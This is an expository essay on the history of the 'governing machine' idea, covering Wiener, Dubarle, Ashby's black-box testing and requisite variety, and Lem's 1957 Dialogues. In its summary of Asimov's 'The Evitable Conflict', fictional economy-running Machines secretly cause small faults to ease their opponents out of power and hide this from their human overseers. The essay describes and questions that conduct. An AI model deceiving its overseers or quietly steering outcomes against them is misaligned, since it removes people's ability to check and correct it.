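# Stanisław Lem on black-box regulators of society and government by machines no one understands

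## The idea of a machine that governs, 1948 to 1956

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish novelist and essayist, known abroad mostly for the novel *Solaris* (1961). He grew up in Lwów, then in Poland and now Lviv in Ukraine, and lived through the German occupation on false papers. After the war his family moved to Kraków, where he studied medicine, skipped his final examinations to avoid becoming an army doctor, and took up writing. He also wrote long philosophical books about technology. One of them, *Summa Technologiae* (1964), contains a thought experiment about a machine that steers a whole society and that nobody, including its builders, can explain. Lem thought people could build such a machine, but he argued against giving it power.

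Suppose a country has let a machine control its credit, prices and investment, and has gone ten years without a slump. One morning the machine orders a profitable steelworks to close. The engineers can show the minister its inputs and outputs, but they cannot trace the millions of adjustments in between, none of which a person made. The order may prevent a crisis three years away, or it may be a fault. The minister has until evening to sign or refuse. Should anyone build a society that depends on such a machine, and if they do, does requiring the minister's signature serve any purpose?

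The idea of a governing machine, one with authority over a society or an economy rather than one that only calculates or advises, predates Lem. It reached newspaper readers in the last week of 1948 through a difficult book of mathematics.

### Steersmen, thermostats and sealed boxes

*Cybernetics*, by Norbert Wiener, treated control and communication in animals and in machines as a single subject. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had spent part of the war working on how to aim guns at moving aircraft. He took the name from the Greek for a ship's pilot. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that Wiener did not know the physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used the word in 1834 for the science of government.

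Feedback occurs when the results of a system's action return to its input. A ship's pilot who sees the bow swing off course turns the rudder against the swing and looks again. This is negative feedback, which corrects a deviation. A thermostat works the same way when it switches the heating on in a cold room. Positive feedback enlarges the deviation. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces a howl, and when a few withdrawals from a bank frighten other depositors, their withdrawals frighten more. Negative feedback goes wrong if it arrives late. Someone under a shower with a long pipe turns the tap to hot, feels no change, turns it further, and gets scalded half a minute later.

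A regulator is the device, person or institution that does the correcting. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, a nurse regulates a patient's drip, and a central bank tries to regulate inflation. A homeostat is a system that keeps its own vital quantities within limits by reacting to whatever disturbs them. The human body is the usual example, since it automatically shivers in the cold and sweats in the heat.

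W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built a machine in the 1940s that he called the homeostat. It had four linked units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the other three. When a magnet strayed past its limits, an automatic switch changed that unit's wiring at random, and the switching went on until the whole machine settled. Ashby had designed this search, but he had not chosen the wiring it ended with. A builder can therefore obtain regulation without choosing, or even knowing, the arrangement that does the regulating. Lem's thought experiment starts from this possibility.

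Such a machine is a black box to an observer who has not traced its wiring, because the observer knows only its inputs and outputs. The term comes from electrical engineering, where it describes a sealed device that an engineer may test by applying any voltage to the input terminals and recording the output, but may not open. Most people use lifts successfully in the same way, without knowing how they work inside.

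The method has a weakness: a rule drawn from the outside of a box can work perfectly until some unrecorded quantity changes. Ashby illustrated this with a pendulum. An observer pulls a 40-centimetre pendulum aside to 30 degrees, lets go, and notes its position every quarter of a second. It passes from 30 degrees to 10, and then to 24 on the other side. The observer infers that 10 degrees is always followed by 24 on the other side. But if the observer holds the pendulum still at 10 degrees and releases it, a quarter of a second later it is at 3 degrees, on the side where it began. The rule fails because the observer did not record the pendulum's speed.

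### Dubarle's machine

*Cybernetics* came out in English on 22 October 1948, in both the United States and Paris. On 28 December *Le Monde* printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic. Its headline announced a new science and a step "towards the governing machine". There was hardly one true computer anywhere at the time, and certainly none in France, as Triclot notes.

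The full French text is in *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group that campaigns against government by computer. Dubarle begins with machines that already existed or looked feasible: a reading aid for the blind, an automatic bibliography, the predictor that aims anti-aircraft guns, a machine to run a postal cheque office, and a chess player. All of them gather information and turn it into knowledge or a decision. He then suggests that a machine might collect figures on production and the market, take account of average human psychology and the measures open to a government at that moment, and work out the most probable course of events. One could even conceive of an apparatus that covered every political decision, for one state or for the planet. Dubarle thinks it might make up for the obvious inadequacy of politicians and their institutions, though he does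 not know whether this would be for good or ill.

Human behaviour is uncertain, so the machine would have to reason in probabilities. Dubarle thought the gun predictor had shown that this could work, since it estimates where a pilot who knows he is under fire will probably be a moment later. For the choice of action he turned to game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. He saw government as a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state that owned the machine would be the shrewdest player in every part of the game and the only one able to coordinate all the parts. Just by playing well, without violence from outside the game, it could leave everyone else to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

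Dubarle did not expect any of it soon. He saw two obstacles, the volume of information and what he called the stability of the prediction. The rules of human games change during play, partly because the players react to the results so far. His example was the Gallup poll, which had wrongly predicted Harry Truman's defeat in the American presidential election eight weeks earlier. As far as Dubarle could judge, only two things would hold the game steady enough to calculate. Either the mass of players would stay unaware of what was going on, while informed players exploited them and perhaps worked to keep them unaware, or the mass would willingly hand their decisions to one or a few privileged players. He saw this ending in a world state that achieved statistical happiness through deliberate injustice, "a world worse than hell for every clear mind" in Wiener's translation.

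He overstated the claim by presenting it as a hard lesson of mathematics, since the article contains no derivation and he hedged the claim himself. His reasoning is still better than the prophecy around it. Voters and merchants, unlike an artillery shell, can read and respond to forecasts of their own behavior, so the owners of a machine that predicts them well have a reason to keep them ignorant.

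Triclot reads the article as a dystopia that also helped the French imagine what computers were for. Louis Couffignal, France's leading designer of calculating machines, was then modelling his own machine on an office full of human clerks, and a computer that administers a country is a larger version of that office. Couffignal's project failed in 1952. Dubarle's view had already become more measured by September 1950, when he wrote in the review *Esprit* that the means for scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

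### Wiener's reply

Wiener (1950) discussed Dubarle over several pages of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his book on cybernetics for the general public. The revised edition of 1954 contains a long translated extract from Dubarle and Wiener's answer. The translation is loose at an important point. Dubarle gives economic phenomena and shifts of opinion as his two examples of regular collective behaviour, but the English keeps only opinion. The French machine takes account of the measures a government could adopt, whereas the English one considers "quantities which it is possible to measure". The next sentence of the translation does mention production and the market, but the English machine still looks more like a forecaster than the French one, which has policies among its inputs from the start.

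Wiener feared that one person or a bloc of people would use such machines to tighten their hold on everyone else. He was not afraid that the machine would take over by itself, because it was far too crude and had, he wrote, not a thousandth part of the independent purpose of a human being. He also feared that, even without a machine, leaders would govern by techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought a kind of governing machine was already running on both sides of the Cold War, in the form of groups of men who made policy by applying game theory mechanically. In *Cybernetics* he had already weighed the good that a better understanding of society might do against the new science's contribution to the concentration of power, and had called the hope that the good would outweigh it "a very slight hope".

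A few pages later, Wiener warns about the machine itself, distinguishing decision-making machines that can learn from those that cannot. A machine that cannot learn is completely literal-minded, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. "Woe to us if we let it decide our conduct", he writes, unless people have first examined the laws of its action and found its principles acceptable. He compares a machine that learns to the genie in the bottle, since there is no guarantee that it will decide as its owners would have decided or would accept. Earlier in the same chapter, he explains that unless the designer builds the rules of chess into a learning machine as fixed constraints, it may turn without notice into a machine doing a totally different task.

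These two worries call for different remedies. If the danger is the people who own the machine, the remedies are political and fairly familiar, such as dividing the power, publishing the orders and voting the owners out. None of these helps with a machine whose laws of action no one can examine. Wiener's condition assumes that someone can examine them, and he does not consider what follows if no one can. He does reject the most tempting response, which is to blame the machine. Anyone who throws responsibility onto a machine, whether or not it can learn, will find that responsibility "coming back seated on the whirlwind", he warns.

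### Asimov's four Machines

In a story published the same year, examining the machines has become impossible. "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), is set in a twenty-first century in which four giant computers, called the Machines, each run the economy of one region of the Earth. War, unemployment and famine are over, but small faults have begun to appear. World Steel has overproduced by twenty thousand tons, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a mercury mine in Spain is producing too little, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid off workers. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, asks the company that makes the Machines to check them.

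The research director replies that no human could. Mathematicians had spent years designing an artificial brain that could do similar calculations. They used that brain to design a more complicated one, and that one to design the next. The Machines are ten such steps removed from anything a person worked out. Byerley then has the steel figures given to a Machine and asks it to explain the discrepancy, and it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

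His four regional deputies can't help, since they have no means of oversight. The one in Shanghai, responsible for half the world's population, cheerfully describes his job as largely a sinecure. The one in Ottawa makes a better point using the example of cotton. Experienced buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and listening to it crackle, but none of them can explain what they are testing. The textile industry pays for their verdicts anyway. People relied on judgments nobody could explain long before machines made them, though a mill can at least compare one buyer's grades with another's.

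Byerley suspects sabotage. He finds that the people connected with the faults belong to the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful men who resent taking orders from a computer, and concludes that they have been ignoring the Machines' instructions. Susan Calvin, a specialist in the behaviour of robots, tells him that disobedience would make no difference. The Machines treat each act of disobedience as data and allow for it in the next instruction, so an executive who departs from the order by his usual amount ends up where the Machine wanted him. This is negative feedback with the human overseer inside the loop. Calvin thinks the Machines cause the faults deliberately. Their built-in First Law forbids them to harm humans. Applied to humanity as a whole, it obliges them to protect themselves, because their destruction would wreck the economy. She believes they are therefore easing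 their opponents out of positions of influence, as gently as possible, and keeping quiet about it because the truth would make people unhappy. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

Calvin's argument is weaker than her tone suggests. She admits it is a guess from long experience, and it would fit any evidence. A Machine that removes its enemies through small deliberate errors and a Machine that has begun to break down would produce the same output for a good while, and Byerley has no independent way to tell them apart. Waste in the Eastern Region, for example, has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent to nearly a tenth, which the deputy there attributes to growth. The First Law makes the ending bearable, because Asimov's readers know he made it reliable. Without that guarantee, Byerley would be in the same position as the minister with the steelworks.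 Lem, who had a low opinion of most science fiction, later praised the story's central idea as serious thinking about the future.

### Cybernetics in Poland

Nobody could conduct this argument in print in Poland. The country had a communist government under Soviet direction, the state had to approve every book before publication, and the Soviet position on cybernetics was hostile. As late as 1954 a standard Soviet dictionary of philosophy defined it as a reactionary pseudoscience. According to Triclot, French communist papers were also hostile and treated cybernetics as a mystification imported from America. Both its American origin and its ambition counted against it. Marxism-Leninism already claimed to be the science of how societies change, and cybernetics was a rival that proposed to describe workers, factories and anti-aircraft guns with the same equations.

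Lem encountered cybernetics in the late 1940s, while working as an assistant in a Kraków seminar on the study of science run by the psychologist Mieczysław Choynowski. The seminar received scientific books from abroad, including Wiener's. To get cybernetics past the censor in his novel *The Magellanic Cloud* (1955), Lem gave it an invented name, *mechaneurystyka*.

The official view of cybernetics became more favourable in the mid-1950s, in large part because armies needed computers and automatic control. In 1955 the main Soviet journal of philosophy printed a defence of cybernetics by two mathematicians, Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov, and a military computer engineer, Anatoly Kitov. In East Germany the philosopher Georg Klaus persuaded the party leadership that cybernetics was compatible with Marxism-Leninism. In October 1956 Poland's own political thaw brought in a new party leadership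 and, for a time, much milder censorship.

The subject mattered more in Poland than in Paris or Boston. Poles lived in a state that tried to coordinate every economic decision, which Dubarle had to imagine. Planners in Warsaw fixed prices and steel output, then dealt with the shortages. Such a government has an obvious use for a science of steering, but less use for one that explains why the steering fails, as Lem's *Dialogues* did in 1957.

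## Lem's Dialogues on planning, crises and governing machines, 1957

Lem (1957) wrote *Dialogues* (*対話* in Hiroo Yamagata's unofficial Japanese translation) between 1954 and December 1956, finishing it two months after the change of party leadership. The book consists of eight conversations in a park between Hylas and Philonous, characters Lem borrowed from the eighteenth-century Irish philosopher George Berkeley. Hylas enthusiastically proposes ideas, and Philonous, who has read more and does most of the talking, criticizes them. The first six conversations are mostly about minds, for instance whether a machine that rebuilt a dead man atom by atom would bring him back or only make a copy. The last two conversations are about society.

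The full title of *Dialogues* lists fifteen subjects. Majewski's study of Lem's essays, *Between an Animal and a Machine* (2018), gives the last three as "capitalism's epilepsy, management machines, designing social systems". The Polish term for "management machines", *maszyny do rządzenia*, literally means "machines for governing", as does Dubarle's *machine à gouverner*.

### Machines that people cannot follow

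Near the end of Dialogue VI, Lem has Philonous describe a new kind of chemical plant, in which the useful substances exist for a fraction of a second inside a stream of burning gas. Human nerves are too slow to keep the reaction going without letting it overheat, so an electronic brain controls it. The man in a white coat who sits at the control panel in popular pictures of automatic factories would have nothing to do here. If the electronic brain breaks down, another one can repair it faster than he could.

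Hylas replies that this only shows machines are quick. Philonous thinks they will also get better at thinking. A hard problem requires keeping many ideas in mind at once, and a human brain can hold only so many. A larger network could combine more facts than any person can keep in mind.

Hylas predicts that people will roughly follow what the machines are doing for a while, but that the gap will widen until the machines produce conclusions nobody can apply or even understand. People will end up as servants of a steel genius, perhaps praying to it. Philonous answers that this happened long ago. Industrial production grew out of human activity and then continued regardless of what anyone wanted, and people came to revere the state, another machine of their own making, almost as a god. He insists that people must not give up control over anything they make, or trust any invention or way of organising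 society to bring a golden age by itself. Nobody will be able to get rid of electronic brains once they exist, so he wants people to think through the worst consequences beforehand.

Philonous states this rule without explaining how anyone can keep control of reasoning that is too hard to follow. His own example of the chemical works counts against him, because the man at the panel is still formally in charge but can't act in the time available.

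### A network of networks

Dialogue VII starts from the complexity of a society. Lem treats each brain as a network of about ten billion cells, and each person as one element in a larger network of people. If one person could act in only ten ways, two people would have a hundred possible combinations of actions, and ten people would have ten billion. Philonous concludes that engineers could not build a person-by-person model of a country even in a thousand years.

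Statistics offer a way around this. A few molecules in a pot of cold water always move as fast as those in boiling water, but they never all do so at once, so the pot never boils by itself. An eccentric factory owner may give his factory to the employees, but the owners will not all do so on the same day. An astronomer predicts a planet's path from its mass, position and speed without tracking its atoms, and a sociologist might find a few quantities that similarly predict a country's course.

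It is hard to choose what a model should include. A human trait that makes no difference under one social system may be decisive under another, and a model that leaves it out will go wrong without warning. Ashby's observer made the same mistake by not recording the pendulum's speed. Philonous therefore expects a simplified model to show fairly reliably that a planned society would fail, but never that it would work.

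### Corrections that arrive late

The theory centres on delay, which Lem illustrates with an autopilot. When a gust pushes the aircraft to the left, the autopilot steers it back to the right a moment later. In a steady wind the aircraft wobbles slightly and stays on course. But if the push changes direction regularly and the autopilot takes exactly half a cycle to respond, it corrects for a push to the left when the wind is already pushing right. Each correction then adds to the deviation, and the aircraft shakes harder and harder even though the autopilot is working as its designers intended.

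Lem explains this in words and sketches. A short formula shows that a single push can be enough:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

Here x(t) is the deviation from the desired value at step t, and k is the strength of the correction. At each step the regulator responds to the deviation one step earlier, because that is the latest information it has. If the deviation is 1 at the start and 0 before that, the regulator does nothing at the first step, because information about the deviation has not reached it yet. After that, the size of the deviation at each step depends on k.

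| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| k = 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 | −1.01 | −2.55 |

With k = 0.5 the deviation swings past zero and dies out. With k = 1 it keeps repeating every six steps. With k = 1.2 each swing goes roughly 30 per cent further than the one before. This agrees with Lem's description of his sketches, where a late correction as large as the deviation keeps the oscillation going and a larger one makes it grow.

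Without the delay, the regulator responds to the current deviation, x(t). With k = 1, the deviation disappears in one step. With k = 1.2, it overshoots to −0.2, then 0.04, and soon becomes negligible. The correction with k = 1 therefore removes the deviation at once when it is made on time, but sustains it indefinitely when it comes one step late. A regulator with this delay can get information sooner or react more gently. Reacting harder, as most people do when a remedy seems not to be working, makes things worse.

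### Boom, slump and what to do about them

In an economy, the delays last months or years. Producers who are selling well expand, and for a time they sell everything they make. But new output keeps arriving after demand has stopped growing, so they cut back and dismiss workers. If x is the stock of unsold goods, and producers each season cut output by the surplus they had a season earlier, the result is the k = 1 row of the table, where glut and shortage alternate every three seasons.

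Real slumps are worse because they also involve positive feedback. The dismissed workers stop buying, so goods pile up even while output falls. Philonous compares such a crisis to a short circuit in the brain. When Hylas asks whether crises are then the epilepsy of capitalism, Philonous replies, in Majewski's translation, "With a grain of salt, one could say that".

The formula keeps k constant, so it leaves out the effect of memory, which mattered a great deal to Lem. People remember the last slump and behave differently in the next. Any law of society therefore holds only for a while. Lem calls systems whose rules shift in this way non-linear, using the word more loosely than a mathematician would.

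Lem describes three ways of dealing with the swings. One is for a government to hold the system together by force. An engineer who lets a machine spend part of its power suppressing its own vibrations wastes energy, but a society that does this uses up people, because it turns beings who think for themselves into passive parts. Philonous's example is fascism, which hides the real purpose of the force behind invented goals such as living space or racial superiority. Animal species do not have this option, because predators starve if they multiply beyond what their prey can support. A society can stay badly out of balance for a long time if someone is willing to hold it there, and Philonous thinks this is why social change so often comes as revolt.

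He credits the gentler way to John Maynard Keynes, the British economist. Investment depends on the profits that producers expect, those expectations depend on the state of the market, and the market depends on investment. Investment is the easiest of these to control, so when purchasing power falls, the state places large orders, even for things it may not need, to make the swing smaller. Philonous says Keynes was practising cybernetics before it existed. He doesn't mention that public works are corrections too, and Lem's own arithmetic implies that they feed the next boom if they start two years late.

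He does not think Keynes can save capitalism anyway. Automation makes goods cheaper but also puts workers out of their jobs, and if every factory in a country were fully automatic, the owners would have no customers with wages to spend. He expects automation to reach this critical stage in about twenty years, which would have been the late 1970s. The argument assumes that nobody finds new work and that the state never taxes the factories and hands out the money. It is the weakest piece of economics in the book, and it matters because it is Philonous's main reason for saying that humanity can't wait.

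The remaining way is to take the system apart and build another according to a plan. Poland had been trying this for about a decade.

### An engine without a governor

Philonous discusses central planning for many pages without naming a country, a leader or an event. He begins his diagnosis with the tendency of managers in every hierarchy to pass decisions up to their superiors, until the few people at the top have more to decide than they can take in. They respond by enlarging the central office. Philonous compares this system to a body that has no automatic reactions and must attend consciously to its heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure. In Majewski's translation, such a body "could not do anything other than working to retain relative balance".

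Under central planning, every piece of news travels from the factory or shop up to the centre, and the response travels back down. A shopkeeper under capitalism who runs out of shoes orders more, but in a planned economy news of the shortage passes through one office after another, and the shoes arrive when people need something else. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, had argued in 1945 that no planner could gather all the knowledge scattered through an economy. Lem's point about timing is separate, since even a planner who gathered all of it would have it too late.

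Incentives make the delay worse. A private producer goes bankrupt if nobody wants its goods, but a socialist producer is accountable for fulfilling the plan, which Lem notes it can do with goods that satisfy nobody. Workers are supposed to be motivated by the usefulness of their work, but each contributes so little to the total that they can't see its effect. Philonous admits that after nearly forty years, output per worker is still lower than under capitalism.

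The authorities could learn from all this, but they block it because they have already predicted in the plan that people will be satisfied. Philonous imagines a ship's captain who makes seasickness punishable by death. A passenger with enough willpower may keep his dinner down, but the ship goes on rolling. In the same way, a government can stop people complaining about bread without producing any, and it then loses the complaints as a source of information. In his novel *Eden* (1959), Lem returned to the subject of rulers who hide what they do.

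Lem compares the swings he saw in planned economies to those of a steam engine with no governor, the device that closes the valve as the speed rises. The man who starts the engine is sure it is perfect. As it runs faster and faster and the building shakes, he first says that all is well, then props up the walls with iron rails. When that fails, he shuts off some of the steam, finds the engine too slow for his purposes, and opens the valve again. In planned economies, Lem saw such swings both in production and in the political line, which alternately tightened and loosened. Officials blamed each change on somebody's dogmatism or lack of firmness, and Philonous finds it odd that no theorist had looked for a regular cause.

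Lem published *Dialogues* in 1957, during Poland's political thaw. He warned that if a government relaxes control and changes nothing else, disturbances grow, and the authorities become frightened and tighten control again. In October 1957 the new leadership closed *Po prostu*, the most outspoken weekly of the thaw.

The same reasoning explains how decent revolutionaries turn into tyrants, even if no one involved is wicked. They build an apparatus of force to use against the enemies of the new order. When production falters for reasons built into the plan, that apparatus already exists and can easily be turned against friends.

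Later critics have often treated this critique as the book's real purpose, and the six dialogues before it as a way to get it past the censor. Majewski doubts that Lem would have written so much philosophy merely to smuggle in an attack on the government, and the text supports him. Philonous never recommends going back to capitalism. He compares socialism to the gas turbine, which was then less efficient than the piston engine but which, he says, engineers were right to keep improving. He wants a socialism full of small automatic loops, in which people looking after their own interests also supply what others need.

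### The governing machine in 1957

Governing machines take up only two paragraphs, late in Dialogue VII. Hylas has read somewhere about an electronic network that would steer all social processes as the supreme authority, and he asks Philonous what he thinks of it. In Yamagata's version of Lem, Philonous calls it a purely theoretical idea of certain cyberneticists. He describes Dubarle's machine, the best-informed player in a game, and a few lines later also mentions Dubarle's statistical happiness.

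Philonous adds that such a machine would rule by economic compulsion, exactly as the market does. He thinks this is why some people hope it will rescue capitalism, while others regard it as an electronic Antichrist. He agrees that somebody may build one some day, but says that somebody could also build a machine for psychological torture, and he can't see why anyone would want either. He says people need a better social system, which an electronic ruler would not give them.

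Philonous dismisses the idea too quickly, because his own theory contains the best argument for it. If planning fails because figures reach the centre slowly and orders return slowly, a fast enough computer would reduce the delay. His theory also contains the best reply, which is that managers who hide shortages from a ministry will hide them from a computer as well.

He also leaves out what Hylas feared in Dialogue VI. Dialogue VII objects to the governing machine because of what it does to people, and does not discuss whether anyone could understand its reasons. Lem did not combine the two worries in this book.

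### How far Lem trusted a designed society

Lem strongly trusted the idea of designing a society but had little trust in any existing design. Since models can't prove that a society will work, Philonous wants real experiments, each lasting ten years or more, with failures abandoned rather than propped up by force. Hylas objects that this makes guinea pigs of millions of people, and compares the planners to pilots trying to cross the Atlantic in the primitive aircraft of the 1910s. Philonous concedes most of the dangers and adds others. People may change themselves to fit the system, and when it fails they will look for people to blame, whether intellectuals, Jews or party members. The worst outcome might be a prosperous, stable society without visible coercion, in which custom has removed all individuality and nobody notices.

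Yet Philonous accepts force at the start against those who resist the new order. Yamagata, in a reader's review on the official site Lem.pl, calls Lem "a staunch (and scary) neo-socialist" partly for this reason, and the text supports him on the matter of force. Philonous has just explained how an apparatus built for use against enemies comes to be used against friends. His safeguard is that sociologists will work out the minimum uniformity the task requires, but he does not say who would hold the government to it.

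Dialogue VIII introduces the differences between people. Hylas wants to breed out stupidity, but Philonous rejects this and says intelligence tests should help people find work that suits them, and must never be used to rank them. He also charts tyranny, democracy and anarchy as if they were ice, water and steam. Tyranny and anarchy each have a region of the chart where no other system can exist, but democracy has none, so it can always slip into one or the other. He admits that the chart can't be used to make predictions.

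His plans for politics are harsher. The ideal system would have no room for competing parties, for the same reason that nobody lets physicists with rival manifestos build a reactor. He calls politicians "a sort of healers of social ailments", in Majewski's translation, meaning quacks. Hylas objects that a tyrant would say much the same, and Philonous replies that astronomers do not impose the distance to the Sun on anyone.

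That reply fails by his own standards. How much freedom to give up for how much bread depends on what people want, unlike the distance to the Sun. In Dialogue VII, Lem has Philonous say that people cannot prove such aims, only choose them, and that they can learn nothing about happiness from cybernetics. If so, they need some way of choosing, and he has just abolished the usual one. Hylas seems to sense this problem when he quotes Dostoevsky's underground man, who would rather go mad than be a piano key. Philonous answers that the theory will allow for such people by predicting how often they occur.

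The book still ends hopefully, with Philonous declaring that "people will build a better world". Lem later thought he had put too much faith in cybernetics when he wrote it.

### Reception

Hardly anyone noticed the *Dialogues*, and Majewski found only three responses in the Polish press of 1957. *Nowa Kultura* printed a note describing the book as reading for a select audience, and Danuta Kępczyńska summarised it in *Nowe Książki*. The only real review, by Wacław Sadkowski in the party daily *Trybuna Ludu*, complained that "Philonous's long rants become boring and pointless". Lem said this was like blaming an omelette for not being a beefsteak. Majewski suspects that Sadkowski may have been writing between the lines, since journalists could not openly praise cybernetics, especially as Lem presented it. Among specialists, only Henryk Greniewski mentioned the book, in his textbook on cybernetics.

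## How Ashby and Beer proposed to control what they could not understand, 1956 to 1962

In *Dialogues*, which Lem was finishing in 1956, Philonous wants people to understand society well enough to design it. In a textbook published that year, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) concluded that people can often control a system even when it is too large or too well sealed for them to understand. Stafford Beer, who ran a research group in the English steel industry, saw this as a way to run companies. By 1960 he was designing a factory with an artificial brain whose workings nobody would need to know, and by 1962 he was trying to make the brain from pond water.

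### Studying a sealed box

Engineers had already dealt with literal black boxes. When a secret, sealed bombsight broke down, somebody had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby wanted a method that would work even for a box that had just fallen from a flying saucer.

The experimenter first decides what to count as input and output, which Ashby pictures as a row of levers and a row of dials. The experimenter then moves the levers and records the lever positions and dial readings at each moment. Since nobody knows anything about the box yet, throwing dice is as good a way as any to choose the moves. When the record is long enough, the experimenter looks for repetition. If a given lever position and dial reading have always led to the same next reading, the experimenter enters that pattern in a table, and a full table predicts the box's behavior. Ashby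 insists that everything anyone can learn about the box comes from rearranging this record.

Often the same combination leads to different results. The experimenter can then settle for averages or look for a quantity missing from the record, like the speed of Ashby's pendulum. That quantity may be hidden inside the box. For example, pulling the cord of a bathroom light sometimes turns it on and sometimes off, so a record of single pulls shows no rule. But someone outside the door can work out whether the light is on by counting the pulls since it was last off. Ashby shows that, in general, past inputs can stand in for a present state the observer can't see. He adds that a system with hidden parts can look miraculous, like a conjuring trick, and that hidden parts may partly explain the brain's apparent foresight.

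Even a perfect table does not reveal the mechanism. Claude Shannon, the American founder of information theory, had shown that indefinitely many networks of switches can produce the same behaviour. This did not trouble Ashby, because he thought people had been operating black boxes all their lives.

### Boxes too large to test

The method works well on small boxes. Suppose a box has eight on-off switches, one lamp and no memory, so the lamp depends only on the current switch positions. The switches have 2⁸ = 256 patterns. Each pattern may light the lamp or leave it dark, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible boxes, a number with 78 digits. Each test of a new pattern rules out half of the remaining candidates. After 255 tests, two are left, and they differ only in how they respond to the one untested pattern.

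Testing all 256 patterns is easy. The trouble comes with more switches, because each extra one doubles the work.

| On-off inputs | Patterns to test | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 13 days |
| 60 | about 1.15 billion billion | about 36,500 years |

Sixty yes-or-no facts would describe an economy very crudely. A minister whose machine has avoided a slump for ten years has seen about 3,650 days of its decisions, covering only a tiny share of the situations it might meet.

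Nobody tests real machines exhaustively. Engineers assume that similar inputs will have similar effects, and Ashby notes that they have usually met other boxes of the same kind before. These assumptions are sensible, and nobody could use a lift without them. But they come from outside the box being tested, and no number of successful tests proves that they hold for the patterns still untried.

A box with memory is harder still. On a door with a keypad, pressing 7 does nothing unless the right digits came before it, so the visitor has to test sequences of keys, and a four-digit code has 10,000 of them. If the visitor does not know how long the code is, no number of failures can show that the door never opens, because a longer sequence might open it. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can work out every machine of this type from the outside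 if the number of its internal states is unknown. A large proportion of them can be worked out by testing, but someone who has tested a box for a year can't be certain that it is one of those.

Ashby advised observers of very large systems to settle for partial knowledge, much as Philonous hoped to describe a country by a few quantities. Such an observer, he writes, "must give up any ambition to know the whole system". An observer can even reduce a whole economy to two states, boom and slump, and study how it passes between them.

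A drawback of summarizing a system is that different summaries can disagree. Ashby's example is the English brewing industry. An exciseman, who knows which buildings are breweries, will report that brewing happens in definite places. A map-maker who tries to mark the brewing county will find that there isn't one, and both are right. A minister who receives summaries of the economy from the treasury and the trade unions may be in the same position, and has no complete description to settle the matter.

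### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's best-known result is about how many different responses a regulator needs. He measured a system's complexity by its variety, which he defined as the number of distinct states it can take, or the logarithm of that number.

Suppose the weather leaves a room too cold by a whole number of degrees, from one to six. The only heater adds three degrees when it is on. Someone reads the thermometer outside and turns the heater on or off.

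| Degrees too cold without heating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | off | off | off | on | on | on |
| Degrees too cold after that | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Using the heater turns six kinds of weather into three room temperatures, and nobody can reduce them to two. Whether the heater is on or off, each kind of weather gives a different room temperature at that setting. Any one room temperature can therefore come from at most two kinds of weather, one for each setting, so six kinds of weather must produce at least three room temperatures.

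This is the law of requisite variety. If D is the set of disturbances, R the regulator's responses and O the outcomes, and V is the logarithm of the number of each, then

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

For the room, this gives log₂(6) − log₂(2) = log₂(3), or about 2.58 − 1 = 1.58 bits. To bring the outcomes down to one, the regulator needs at least six responses. Those responses must also counteract the disturbances, since a heater with six settings a hundredth of a degree apart would leave the room about as cold as before.

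The inequality is a fact about how entries can fit into a table, so no invention can get round it. It assumes that when the regulator's response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Ashby gives a weaker version for cases where they don't. Thick walls, for example, might even out the cold so that one and two degrees have the same effect, as do three and four, and five and six. Each room temperature could then come from as many as four kinds of weather, and the minimum number of outcomes would fall from three to two.

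This exception matters for governments because people adjust to most economic disturbances before they reach a minister. A shopkeeper reorders shoes, or a family eats potatoes when bread is expensive. A central regulator needs only enough variety to handle the disturbances that remain after such adjustments. Ashby's law supports the small automatic loops that Lem's Philonous had asked for as much as it supports a giant computer in the capital.

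Ashby argued that one person can regulate very little. In one exercise, a general learns about the enemy from ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at two bits a letter, so he receives 576,000 bits a day. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Even with perfect intelligence, he can't counter an enemy whose movements vary by more than that in a day. Ashby then applied the law to dictators. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, as a regulator, "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly described it as total. This claim concerns only Hitler's own capacity, since thousands of officials did the rest of the regulating. Ashby left it to be tested in the future.

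Ashby also showed that if a regulator works perfectly, whoever sets its target has complete control of the outcome, since no disturbance gets through. With a perfect thermostat, for example, the person who turns the dial fully determines the room's temperature. Wiener's fear about the owners of a governing machine follows from this, provided the machine accepts a target from them. Ashby warned that stability can be undesirable. Burning petrol, for example, returns to burning after a small disturbance, which is a problem for a fireman trying to put it out.

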